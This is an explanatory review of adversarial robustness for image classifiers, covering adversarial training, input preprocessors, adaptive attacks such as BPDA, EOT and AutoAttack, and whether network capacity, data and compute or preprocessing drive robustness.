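# Combining input preprocessing with adversarial training for neural network robustness

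## Background: adversarial training, input preprocessing and how they are combined

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "frog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make the classifier get it wrong. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. It has little in common with random damage, because the attacker computes it from the classifier itself. One defence, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked pictures. Another, input preprocessing, cleans each picture before the network receives it. Engineers can combine the two, but researchers disagree about how much preprocessing helps a network that has already had adversarial training.

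### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Most work on this subject measures it with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual budget is 8, or 8/255 (about 0.031) when the values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker can therefore change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can independently change each of the other 3,071 values by up to 8.

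Such small shifts add up. Suppose the score for "frog" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values on the 0-to-1 scale, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves each value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Shifts of the same size in random directions typically move the score by only about 0.017, because they mostly cancel. Real networks are not simple sums, but chosen shifts still change their scores more than random ones do, so a network that handles random noise well can still fail under attack.

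The ℓ∞ budget is a narrow convention. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it does not match real threats well, but they defend it as a precise test because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) formally states the strict definition, under which a picture counts only if no allowed change causes an error. Experimenters cannot try every allowed change, so they report accuracy under the attacks they ran, which can be higher than the strict figure but never lower. A robust accuracy figure therefore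 means little without the attack and the budget.

### Adversarial training

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average, where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average:

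$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximization represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss the most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

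Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps and stays inside the budget. With their settings for CIFAR-10, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a training picture x with label y, and add a random amount between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
2. Run the result through the network, compute the loss, and trace it back to the pixels. This gives the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
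3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 away from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255.
5. Go through steps 2 to 4 seven times in all.
6. Adjust the network's weights so as to lower the loss on the final picture, keeping the original label y.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the pulling back, each move of the attack is

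$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

If the random start moves the example pixel from 120 to 125 and the gradient there is positive, the next step moves it to 127. The step after that would take it to 129, but the limit cuts this back to 128, and the pixel stays there as long as the gradient keeps its sign.

Step 6 treats the attacked picture as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the best attack, so it isn't obvious that the step helps with the min-max problem. To justify it, Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the attacker's best point is a valid downhill direction for the whole problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs.

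Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy. The same network's robust accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, from 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full size ε, to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every weight update first needs several passes through the network to build the attack. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, estimate that it takes around nine times the arithmetic of ordinary training. This is a large part of why a preprocessor that adds little computation would be useful.

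### Preprocessors

A preprocessor is a function T that changes the image before the classifier F receives it, so the defended model is F(T(x)). The attacker's budget ε applies to the input of T, so an attack succeeds if some image z within ε of x makes F(T(z)) wrong, however much T(z) differs from T(x).

The main families work as follows.

- **Quantisation** rounds every pixel value to one of a few allowed levels, in the hope that the perturbation disappears in the rounding. With k evenly spaced levels and values v from 0 to 1, the rule is T(v) = ⌊(k−1)v + 0.5⌋/(k−1), so that k = 2 turns everything fully dark or fully bright.
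- **Compression**, usually JPEG, discards fine detail that people hardly miss, and some of the perturbation may go with it.
- **Filtering** replaces each pixel with some combination of its neighbours. A median filter takes their middle value; a bilateral filter averages them, giving more weight to neighbours that are close by and similar in colour, which smooths flat areas and keeps edges sharp.
- **Added noise** shifts every pixel value by a fresh random amount, so that the attacker cannot know exactly which picture the network will receive.
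- **Trained denoisers**, also called purifiers, are networks that learn to turn an attacked picture back into a clean one. A recent example is *FlowPure* (2025), which learns a continuous transformation from perturbed pictures to clean ones.

Some defences apply several of these in sequence. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) applies a random transformation that destroys part of the image, including the perturbation, and then uses a purifier to rebuild the image before passing it to the classifier.

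### Three ways of combining the two

The arrangement that requires the least computation puts T in front of a network that has already finished its adversarial training. F keeps its weights, and one preprocessor can serve several classifiers, but F was trained on attacked images, which may look quite different from T's outputs. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines denoisers used in this way. The standard method trains the denoiser on examples crafted against the classifier alone, which does not prepare it for attacks on the denoiser itself.

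Alternatively, the engineer fixes T beforehand and adversarially trains the network on T's outputs. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(F_\theta(T(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\right]$$

Stalder and colleagues add a layer of noise and bilateral filtering at the front of the network, in both training and use. The network can then adapt to side effects of the preprocessing T, such as lost detail. But if T makes the gradient unreliable and the attack used in training cannot work around that, the network trains on weak adversarial examples. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that many such combined defences were less robust than adversarial training alone.

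When T has weights of its own, call them φ, it can also learn together with the network, against attacks on the whole:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(F_\theta(T_\phi(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\right]$$

Zhou and colleagues use the term "joint adversarial training" in their paper's title, and their method crafts attacks against the denoiser and classifier together but updates only the denoiser. This places the method between full joint training and adding a denoiser to an already trained network.

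### Attacking the whole defended model

How robust these combinations look depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defended model, including the preprocessor. Carlini and colleagues justify this demanding standard by Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep fresh random draws secret, such as the noise added to a particular image, but not the distribution they come from.

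Many papers also test against an attacker who knows F but is unaware of T, called "gray-box", "oblivious" or "preprocessor-blind". The choice of attacker can change which defence looks best. *FlowPure*, for example, has two versions. The deterministic version achieves the leading results against preprocessor-blind attacks, while the version using Gaussian noise beats earlier purifiers against fully adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues consider success against an unaware attacker a bare minimum that provides almost no evidence of robustness to later attacks.

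**Gradient masking.** PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient, so they can fail when a defence makes the gradient useless, which is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but the attack cannot find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports this problem in seven of the nine defences examined and describes three causes. Gradients are "shattered" when an operation such as rounding leaves them missing or wrong, and "stochastic" when they depend on randomness at test time. They can also vanish or explode in very long computations, such as when a preprocessor runs a network repeatedly.

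Gradient masking has symptoms that anyone can check for. A one-step attack should never beat an iterative one, and an attack without access to the gradient should not beat one that has it. Random guessing within the perturbation limit should not find adversarial examples that PGD missed. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image; if it doesn't, the attack is faulty.

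**BPDA.** Backward pass differentiable approximation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced, deals with preprocessors that have no usable gradient. Quantisation shows the difficulty well. Nudge a pixel value a little and the rounded value almost always stays put, so the slope is zero and PGD receives no direction. BPDA runs the picture through the real T on the way forward, and on the way back, when computing gradients, uses a smooth stand-in for T. The crudest stand-in is the identity function, as if T had done nothing. This is often good enough, because a preprocessor is supposed to return a picture close to the one it received. For quantisation Chen and colleagues use a closer match, a weighted average of the allowed levels in which the nearest levels weigh most:

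$$g(v) = \frac{\sum_t c_t\, e^{-\alpha |v - c_t|}}{\sum_t e^{-\alpha |v - c_t|}}$$

Here the c's are the levels, and α (no longer the step size) controls the sharpness, with larger values bringing g closer to true rounding. The forward pass still has to use the real T. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker or stopped working. Since each step is slightly off, BPDA often needs more steps than plain PGD.

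**EOT.** Expectation over transformation is the counterpart for random preprocessors. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it for a different purpose, to make pictures that go on fooling a classifier when the camera angle changes. Against added noise, a gradient from a single draw is partly an accident of that draw. EOT averages over n independent draws r₁, …, rₙ of the randomness:

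$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(F(T_r(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(F(T_{r_i}(x)), y)$$

The attacker then finds a perturbation that works on average across random draws. The attacker needs both techniques against a preprocessor that adds noise and then rounds.

**AutoAttack.** *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which researchers have mostly used since then as their common measure of robustness. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these maximises the usual loss, which flattens out when the network is extremely confident. The other avoids this problem by maximising a ratio of differences between class scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for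 the smallest change that produces an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and needs no gradient. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.04% under AutoAttack, down from the reported 47.04%.

AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised defences. It averages 20 gradients at each step (EOT) and drops FAB, whose results lie so close to the boundary between classes that a little randomness undoes them. This version matters for any preprocessor that adds noise, because the standard one underestimates the attacker. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy (2026)* still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark, and credits its fixed settings, convergence checks and variety of attacks.

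AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack. It uses the gradients the defended model supplies, so if a preprocessor blocks them, the evaluator has to build a differentiable substitute for it (BPDA). Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence, and Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a network with a preprocessor than for a plain network.

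### Capacity, data and compute

A network's capacity is how complex a function it can represent. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they use width (the number of filters or units in each layer), depth (the number of layers) or the number of parameters. The wide residual networks common in this field are named for their depth and width. For example, WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

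A two-dimensional example shows why robustness can require more capacity. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the small squares around them, each containing all the allowed perturbations of one point. A boundary that goes around every square has to bend more, and a more complicated boundary requires a larger network, as Mądry and colleagues also found in experiments. *One Bit Matters* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2018) uses "capacity" slightly differently, to mean the smallest number of parameters with which a network can memorise a given training set. This measures the capacity a dataset requires, whereas width and depth measure the capacity a network has.

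Training data and training compute are separate resources. Data means the number of different pictures, which may include artificial ones from an image generator. Compute means the total arithmetic done in training, usually counted in floating point operations (FLOPs). Stalder and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the operations needed to run the network once on one picture by 27, to account for an adversarial training step, and then by the number of pictures processed. Compute therefore depends on both the size of the network and the length of training. One pass through their WRN-28-10 takes about six times as many operations as one through the narrower WRN-28-4 (10.49 against 1.69 billion), so the smaller network uses the same compute if it processes about six times as many pictures.

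Robustness can also change while the number of parameters stays fixed. Stalder and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 without a preprocessor, first for 400 epochs with 1 million synthetic images and then again for 2,400 epochs with 20 million. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 61.60% to 64.40%. So when a preprocessor seems to reduce the resources a defence needs, it has to be clear whether it saved parameters, training images or computation.

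### Three views of what preprocessing adds

Some researchers hold that robustness requires capacity, data and compute, and that no simple operation on the input can replace them. Others, drawing on the work of Wang and colleagues, argue that a robust network uses much of its capacity to handle adversarial features, the patterns that perturbations create. On this view, a preprocessor that removes those patterns does part of the network's work, so a smaller network is enough. Sceptics following Athalye and Tramèr argue that the apparent gains come mostly from testing against weak attacks, and that they shrink or vanish once the attacker takes the preprocessor into account.

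## The view that robustness has to be bought with capacity, data and compute

The usual form of this view comes from Mądry and colleagues, who argued in 2017 from geometry and experiments that a robust network has to be larger than an ordinary one. Later researchers argued that robustness also requires more training data and compute.

### The geometric argument

An example with three points shows how robustness can require a bent boundary. Two points of class A are at (0, 1.5) and (4, 1.5), and one point of class B is between them and slightly lower, at (2, 1). A horizontal line at height 1.25 separates the classes. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to ε, each point becomes a square with sides of 2ε. The line still separates the squares up to ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.75 no straight line does, because the B square reaches up to 1.75 while the A squares on both sides of it reach down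 to 0.75. An upside-down V that passes between the squares still separates them. A weighted sum of the coordinates can produce the straight line, but a network needs hidden units to produce the V.

Mądry and colleagues therefore consider the architecture decisive. Once the data and ε are fixed, the lowest adversarial loss that training can reach depends only on which functions the network can represent. If no choice of weights gives the bent boundary, longer training cannot produce it.

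The extra capacity needed for robustness depends on where the data lie. If the B point were at (2, −5), a straight line would still be enough at ε = 0.75. So robustness can require a larger network, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does for real images.

### Experiments with wider networks

Mądry and colleagues began with MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their smallest network had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and then a layer of 64 units, and they repeatedly doubled all three numbers. They trained networks of each size on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, with ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Small networks learned to classify digits when trained on clean images, but under PGD training they gave every image the same class. Such a network is right about a tenth of the time, and no attack can lower that figure.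 The adversarial loss fell as the networks grew.

A CIFAR-10 experiment compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide, which has very roughly a hundred times the parameters. After PGD training, the narrow network correctly classified 79.4% of clean pictures and 43.7% of pictures under a twenty-step PGD attack. The wide one reached 87.3% and 45.8%, so the extra width raised clean accuracy by nearly eight points but robust accuracy by only about two. The choice of training attack mattered far more. Networks trained on FGSM examples at the same ε learned to recognise those examples and had no robustness to PGD.

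Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had earlier varied width more finely and on harder pictures. They used Google's Inception v3 classifier and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and for each factor trained one network with adversarial training and one without. Clean accuracy rose with width in both cases, so they measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy on attacked pictures to accuracy on clean ones. With adversarial training, this ratio kept rising with width, and for one-step attacks it approached 1 at twice the normal width. Without adversarial training, it peaked at an intermediate width and then declined.

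The ratio near 1 overstates these networks' robustness, because Kurakin and colleagues trained them on one-step attacks. At ε = 8, their normal-width network had 74.5% accuracy against the one-step attack it had trained on, but 3.0% against the iterative version of the same attack. Wider networks mostly did better against iterative attacks too, but none came close to a ratio of 1. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, without benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. A year later, Mądry and colleagues made such training work on much smaller images. The Inception experiment provides decent evidence of the direction of the effect, but little evidence of its size under strong attacks.

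### Why small networks fail to train

When a small network collapses to a single class, it may be unable to represent a robust classifier, or training may be unable to find one. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that the problem is often the training. They point out that other researchers have made small robust networks by training a large network and then pruning much of it. Robust weights therefore exist for small networks, but adversarial training with a constant ε fails to find them.

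Liu and colleagues begin their explanation with linear classifiers. They prove that above a certain ε, the best classifier has all its weights at zero and so ignores the image. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but these usually start training with weights close to zero, and they observed similar behaviour there. They tracked ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, through its first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10 and found that with a larger ε, the gradients were smaller and the network stayed near its starting point for longer.

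Dead units make this worse. A standard hidden unit (a ReLU) outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, and a dead unit outputs zero for every picture. Adversarial training tends to favour dead units, since no perturbation can change their output. If every unit in one layer dies, no information about the picture reaches the later layers and no gradient reaches the earlier ones, so the network permanently gives every picture the same answer. A narrow layer has fewer units to lose, which is why the failure mostly occurs in small networks at large ε.

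There is a separate difficulty late in training. A tiny change in the weights can make a completely different perturbation the best attack, and the gradient then jumps. Liu and colleagues bound the difference between the gradients at two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le a\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon b$$

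Here 𝓛_ε is the adversarial loss, and the constants a and b limit how quickly the ordinary gradient changes with the weights and with the input image. In ordinary training ε is zero, so nearby weights have similar gradients and training can converge. In adversarial training, the gradient can jump by as much as 2εb between two sets of weights, however close they are.

Their remedy is to raise ε gradually to its final value. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a linear rise increased robust accuracy from 42.7% to 44.3% under a 100-step attack, without extra compute. The gain is modest, and this network would have trained anyway. Still, the pruning results weaken the inference that robust functions must need many parameters if small networks fail under PGD training, since width helps partly by making a robust solution easier to find.

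### Theoretical results

Preetum Nakkiran (2019) proved in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity* that a task can require a more complex classifier for robustness than for accuracy. He constructed classification tasks in which a simple classifier is accurate even under random noise, but every simple classifier fails under adversarial attack and a more complex one withstands it. The tasks are artificial, so the theorem does not establish whether this gap exists for photographs.

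In one example of this type, each input has 10,000 values, all either +1 or −1, and the label is also +1 or −1. Each value independently agrees with the label 51% of the time. Adding up the values and taking the sign gives the right label about 98% of the time, because the correct side leads by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 100. An attacker who can move every value by 0.5 can shift the sum by 5,000, which is easily enough to change its sign. Under this attack, about the best any linear classifier can do is rely on a single value and be right 51% of the time. But a classifier that first rounds every value to the nearer of −1 and +1 is still right about 98% of the time, since a shift of 0.5 cannot carry a value past zero. The only added complexity is the rounding step, which an engineer could equally well put in a preprocessor.

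Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a lower bound on the number of parameters. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For a network f with p parameters that fits n training examples of dimension d, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors,

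$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

It takes roughly n parameters to fit the training labels at all, and roughly nd to fit them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant around 1.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. With 50,000 parameters, just enough to fit the labels, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is √3,072, or about 55. For WRN-28-10, which has about 36 million parameters, the bound is about 2. It falls to 1 at 154 million parameters.

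These figures illustrate the formula and shouldn't be read as a specification, because the theorem has several conditions:

- The labels contain some randomness, and the network fits them more closely than anyone could by knowing only the true pattern.
- The inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry (or from a mixture of such distributions), under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian noise has this property.
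- The weights are not astronomically large, and the output varies smoothly with them.

Photographs meet the isoperimetry condition loosely at best. Neighbouring pixels mostly vary together, so the effective dimension is probably far below 3,072 and the required number of parameters correspondingly lower. The theorem uses Euclidean distance, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 budget limits the change to each pixel value. The bound is necessary but not sufficient for smoothness, so a network with 154 million parameters can still be very unsmooth. The theorem also applies only to networks that fit their training set, and a network trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures may never do so.

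A recent theorem reaches a similar conclusion in a different setting. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Their attacker shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ. For a one-layer transformer with linear attention, working on regression problems with Gaussian data, they show that the largest tolerable shift grows at least as fast as the square root of m, the dimension of each attention head:

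$$\rho_{\max} \ge C\sqrt{m}$$

If the tolerable shift grows exactly with the square root of the head dimension m, quadrupling m doubles the shift a model can tolerate. Zhang and colleagues tested this on synthetic regression tasks with m between 4 and 1,024, deliberately breaking some of the theorem's assumptions. They measured an exponent of 0.453 instead of the theoretical 0.5, so quadrupling m multiplies the tolerable shift by about 1.9.

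They also tested 21 real language models of up to 7 billion parameters, using a cruder attack that flips the labels of some examples in the prompt. The share of flipped labels a model could tolerate tended to rise with capacity, but only among models that could already do the task. Even then, a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family (0.60 against 0.57, with four examples in the prompt). The quantitative law therefore rests on synthetic data and a simplified model. Because it concerns shifted tasks rather than perturbed pixels, it is more an analogy than evidence for image classifiers.

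### Scaling laws for adversarial training

The most thorough measurements come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures. The pictures came from seven versions of image generators that differed in quality. To these runs they fitted curves that relate the loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training pictures D. For ideal synthetic data, with the same statistics as real photographs, the curve is

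$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows, but E remains no matter how large both become. Lower-quality data increase both E and B. The loss here combines performance on clean and attacked images.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that a training run takes about 7,822 × N × D floating point operations. The usual estimate for a language model is 6 × N × D, with D counted in words or word fragments. Much of the difference arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the picture, and the ten attack steps multiply the work again. The best use of a larger compute budget is to increase N in proportion to compute to the power 0.48 and D in proportion to compute to the power 0.52. With a hundred times the compute, the network should be about 9 times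 as large and see about 11 times as many pictures.

By this standard, earlier record networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. The previous best was a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. They also estimate that halving the network from its optimal size requires only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. Capacity and compute are thus partly interchangeable, so one can get a small robust network by training it for longer, without a preprocessor. A preprocessor meant to save parameters has to be compared with this alternative.

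The outlook for scaling is poor. On the fitted curve, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. That is about 700 million times the compute used for the study's best network, which took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations by the formula above. The exact number is very uncertain because it extends the curve across nine orders of magnitude, and the curve comes from one family of networks and one training recipe. The finding that each further point of robust accuracy takes far more compute than the last is more secure.

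The 90% ceiling may have more to do with the test than with the networks. Three members of the research team tried to identify the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network got wrong. Assuming they would have recognised the 7,371 it got right, their average accuracy was 90.46%, very close to the fitted limit. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced a convincing picture of something else. With those pictures excluded, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%. Three people are a very small sample, and the agreement between their accuracy and the fitted limit could be partly luck, but the invalid pictures suggest that 100% is the wrong target at ε = 8/255.

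### The leading robust networks

Researchers usually take record robust accuracies from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of its entries have been tested empirically, not proven robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found no entries from after 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry is a modified WRN-94-16, with 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) built it from the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which had reached 73.71% robust accuracy after training on 500 million samples.

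On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, Amini and colleagues reported 62.12% with a modified Swin-L, a large image transformer, up from the previous best of 59.56%. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network of similar size, remain the standard choices. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses robust versions of both, each trained for 300 passes through the data.

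| Network | Test set and budget | Parameters | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 267 million | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79 million | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 365 million | 73.71% |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 365 million | 75.28% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | ImageNet, 4/255 | about 197 million | 62.12% |

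All of these networks are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel calculated that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on clean images, against 99.50% for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, the ten most robust average 77.94%, against 91.00%. Some of that difference comes from comparing different architectures. But across all 30 robust ImageNet networks in the survey, clean accuracy averaged 8.5 points below that of an ordinarily trained network with the same or a closely related design.

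### Objections

Capacity limits how well a network can fit attacked training pictures, but the larger problem is often new pictures. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a large enough network reached almost zero robust error on the training set. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures is still around 75% at best, so fitting the training pictures cannot be the main obstacle for such networks. More data narrows the gap between training and test robustness, which is consistent with the separate data term in the scaling law and with the theorems of Schmidt and colleagues on how many examples robust learning needs. Stalder and colleagues also improved robustness at a fixed network size by using more pictures and longer training.

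Leaderboard ranks also show that the training recipe and data can outweigh a large difference in network size. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the CIFAR-10 ranks of several networks. Two of them share the WRN-70-16 architecture but rank 5th and 43rd, while a WRN-28-10 with about a seventh of their parameters ranks 9th.

Width also does very little without adversarial training. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) widened ordinarily trained networks on three datasets of small images and attacked the images that each network had classified correctly. Wider networks withstood FGSM and PGD better, but they did no better against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation by optimising a different objective. They also found that the gradients of the loss shrink as networks widen, which gives FGSM and PGD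 a weaker signal. This looks like a mild, accidental form of gradient masking, although the comparison is imperfect because the Carlini–Wagner attack measured perturbations by Euclidean distance.

The CIFAR-10 figures from Mądry and colleagues do not have that problem, and they support the conclusion. Without adversarial training, making the network ten times as wide raised accuracy under FGSM from 27.5% to 32.7%, but under PGD only from 0.8% to 3.5%. Even the narrow network reached 43.7% under PGD with adversarial training.

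The current record also fits poorly with the capacity view. Amini and colleagues gained their last 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 by inserting an operation into the finished network, without a larger network or another long training run. The operation replaces values close to a channel's average with the average itself, which removes small variations, including some of those an attacker causes. This can also flatten the gradients that attacks follow, so the gain deserves the same scrutiny as one from quantisation. If the gain holds up, a simple fixed operation added about half as much robust accuracy as Bartoldson and colleagues gained over the previous record with a larger network and more compute.

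## The view that preprocessing can take over part of the network's work

If a simple fixed operation makes a network more robust, it may be doing something that the network would otherwise have to learn. Wang and colleagues made the main case for this in *One Bit Matters*, which explains adversarial examples as the abuse of redundant information in the input. The argument for preprocessing has four steps:

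1. An image contains a lot of detail that has nothing to do with its label.
2. Attackers put their perturbations into this detail.
3. A robust network has to learn to ignore the detail, which takes capacity.
4. A preprocessor that discards the detail first frees this capacity, so a smaller network is enough.

Four of the same five researchers stated the last step most directly in a companion paper, *The Helmholtz Method* (Friedland, Wang and colleagues, 2018). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of JPEG compression. Accuracy hardly changed until compression began to "cut into the content", then dropped steeply. They estimated that a classifier needs only about 1.4 of the 24 bits in each pixel, and suggested that a network's early layers mostly learn to discard the rest. A network with 0.70 million parameters could do better than one with 1.69 million.

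The 1.4-bit figure is rough because the calculation takes the logarithm of the sum of JPEG's rounding steps when it should average their logarithms. The two networks also differed in design, so the smaller one's success may have little to do with compression. Friedland and colleagues did not attack any of these networks, so the experiments only measure clean accuracy.

### Two bits and a redundant third

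Wang and colleagues begin with a tiny network that tests whether two bits, x₁ and x₂, are equal. They then add a third bit, x₃, which doesn't affect the answer but doubles the number of possible inputs from four to eight.

A network for this task needs only two hidden units. One fires when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5, which means both bits are 1. The other fires when x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.5, which means both are 0. The output is "equal" if either unit fires. If x₃ is also connected to the first unit with a weight of 1, the network still classifies x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 correctly when x₃ is 0, because the first unit's sum is 1 and neither unit fires. If an attacker changes x₃ to 1, that sum becomes 2, the first unit fires and the network wrongly answers "equal".

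Wang and colleagues tried every combination of −1, 0 and 1 for the two weights on x₃. Only the combination with both weights at zero made no mistakes. In the network above, each of the other eight combinations gets between one and three of the eight inputs wrong. (Their own table has up to six failures per combination. That can't be a plain count of wrong inputs, since the network is always right on the four inputs with x₃ = 0, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

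They generalise from this example to a picture of the trained network as a "bit eraser", which removes irrelevant bits until the input matches a pattern it has learned. In this picture, an attack works by adding more irrelevant bits than the network has learned to erase. They borrow the principle from the physics of computing that copying a bit need not take energy but erasing one does.

### Whether ignoring detail takes capacity

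In the example, the network has to ignore x₃, which it can do without extra hidden units by setting two weights to zero. But training may never set them to zero. If x₃ is 0 in every training example, the gradient for its weights is always zero, so they keep their random initial values.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a general version of this. In their setting the inputs have d dimensions, and the training data never vary in ℓ of them. Of the network's m hidden units, k are active for a given input. With standard starting weights, the gradient of the output in the unused directions is, with high probability, at least

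$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, this is about 0.35, regardless of the number of pixels. The length of the image grows with the number of pixels, so a perturbation that is small relative to a large image can change the answer.

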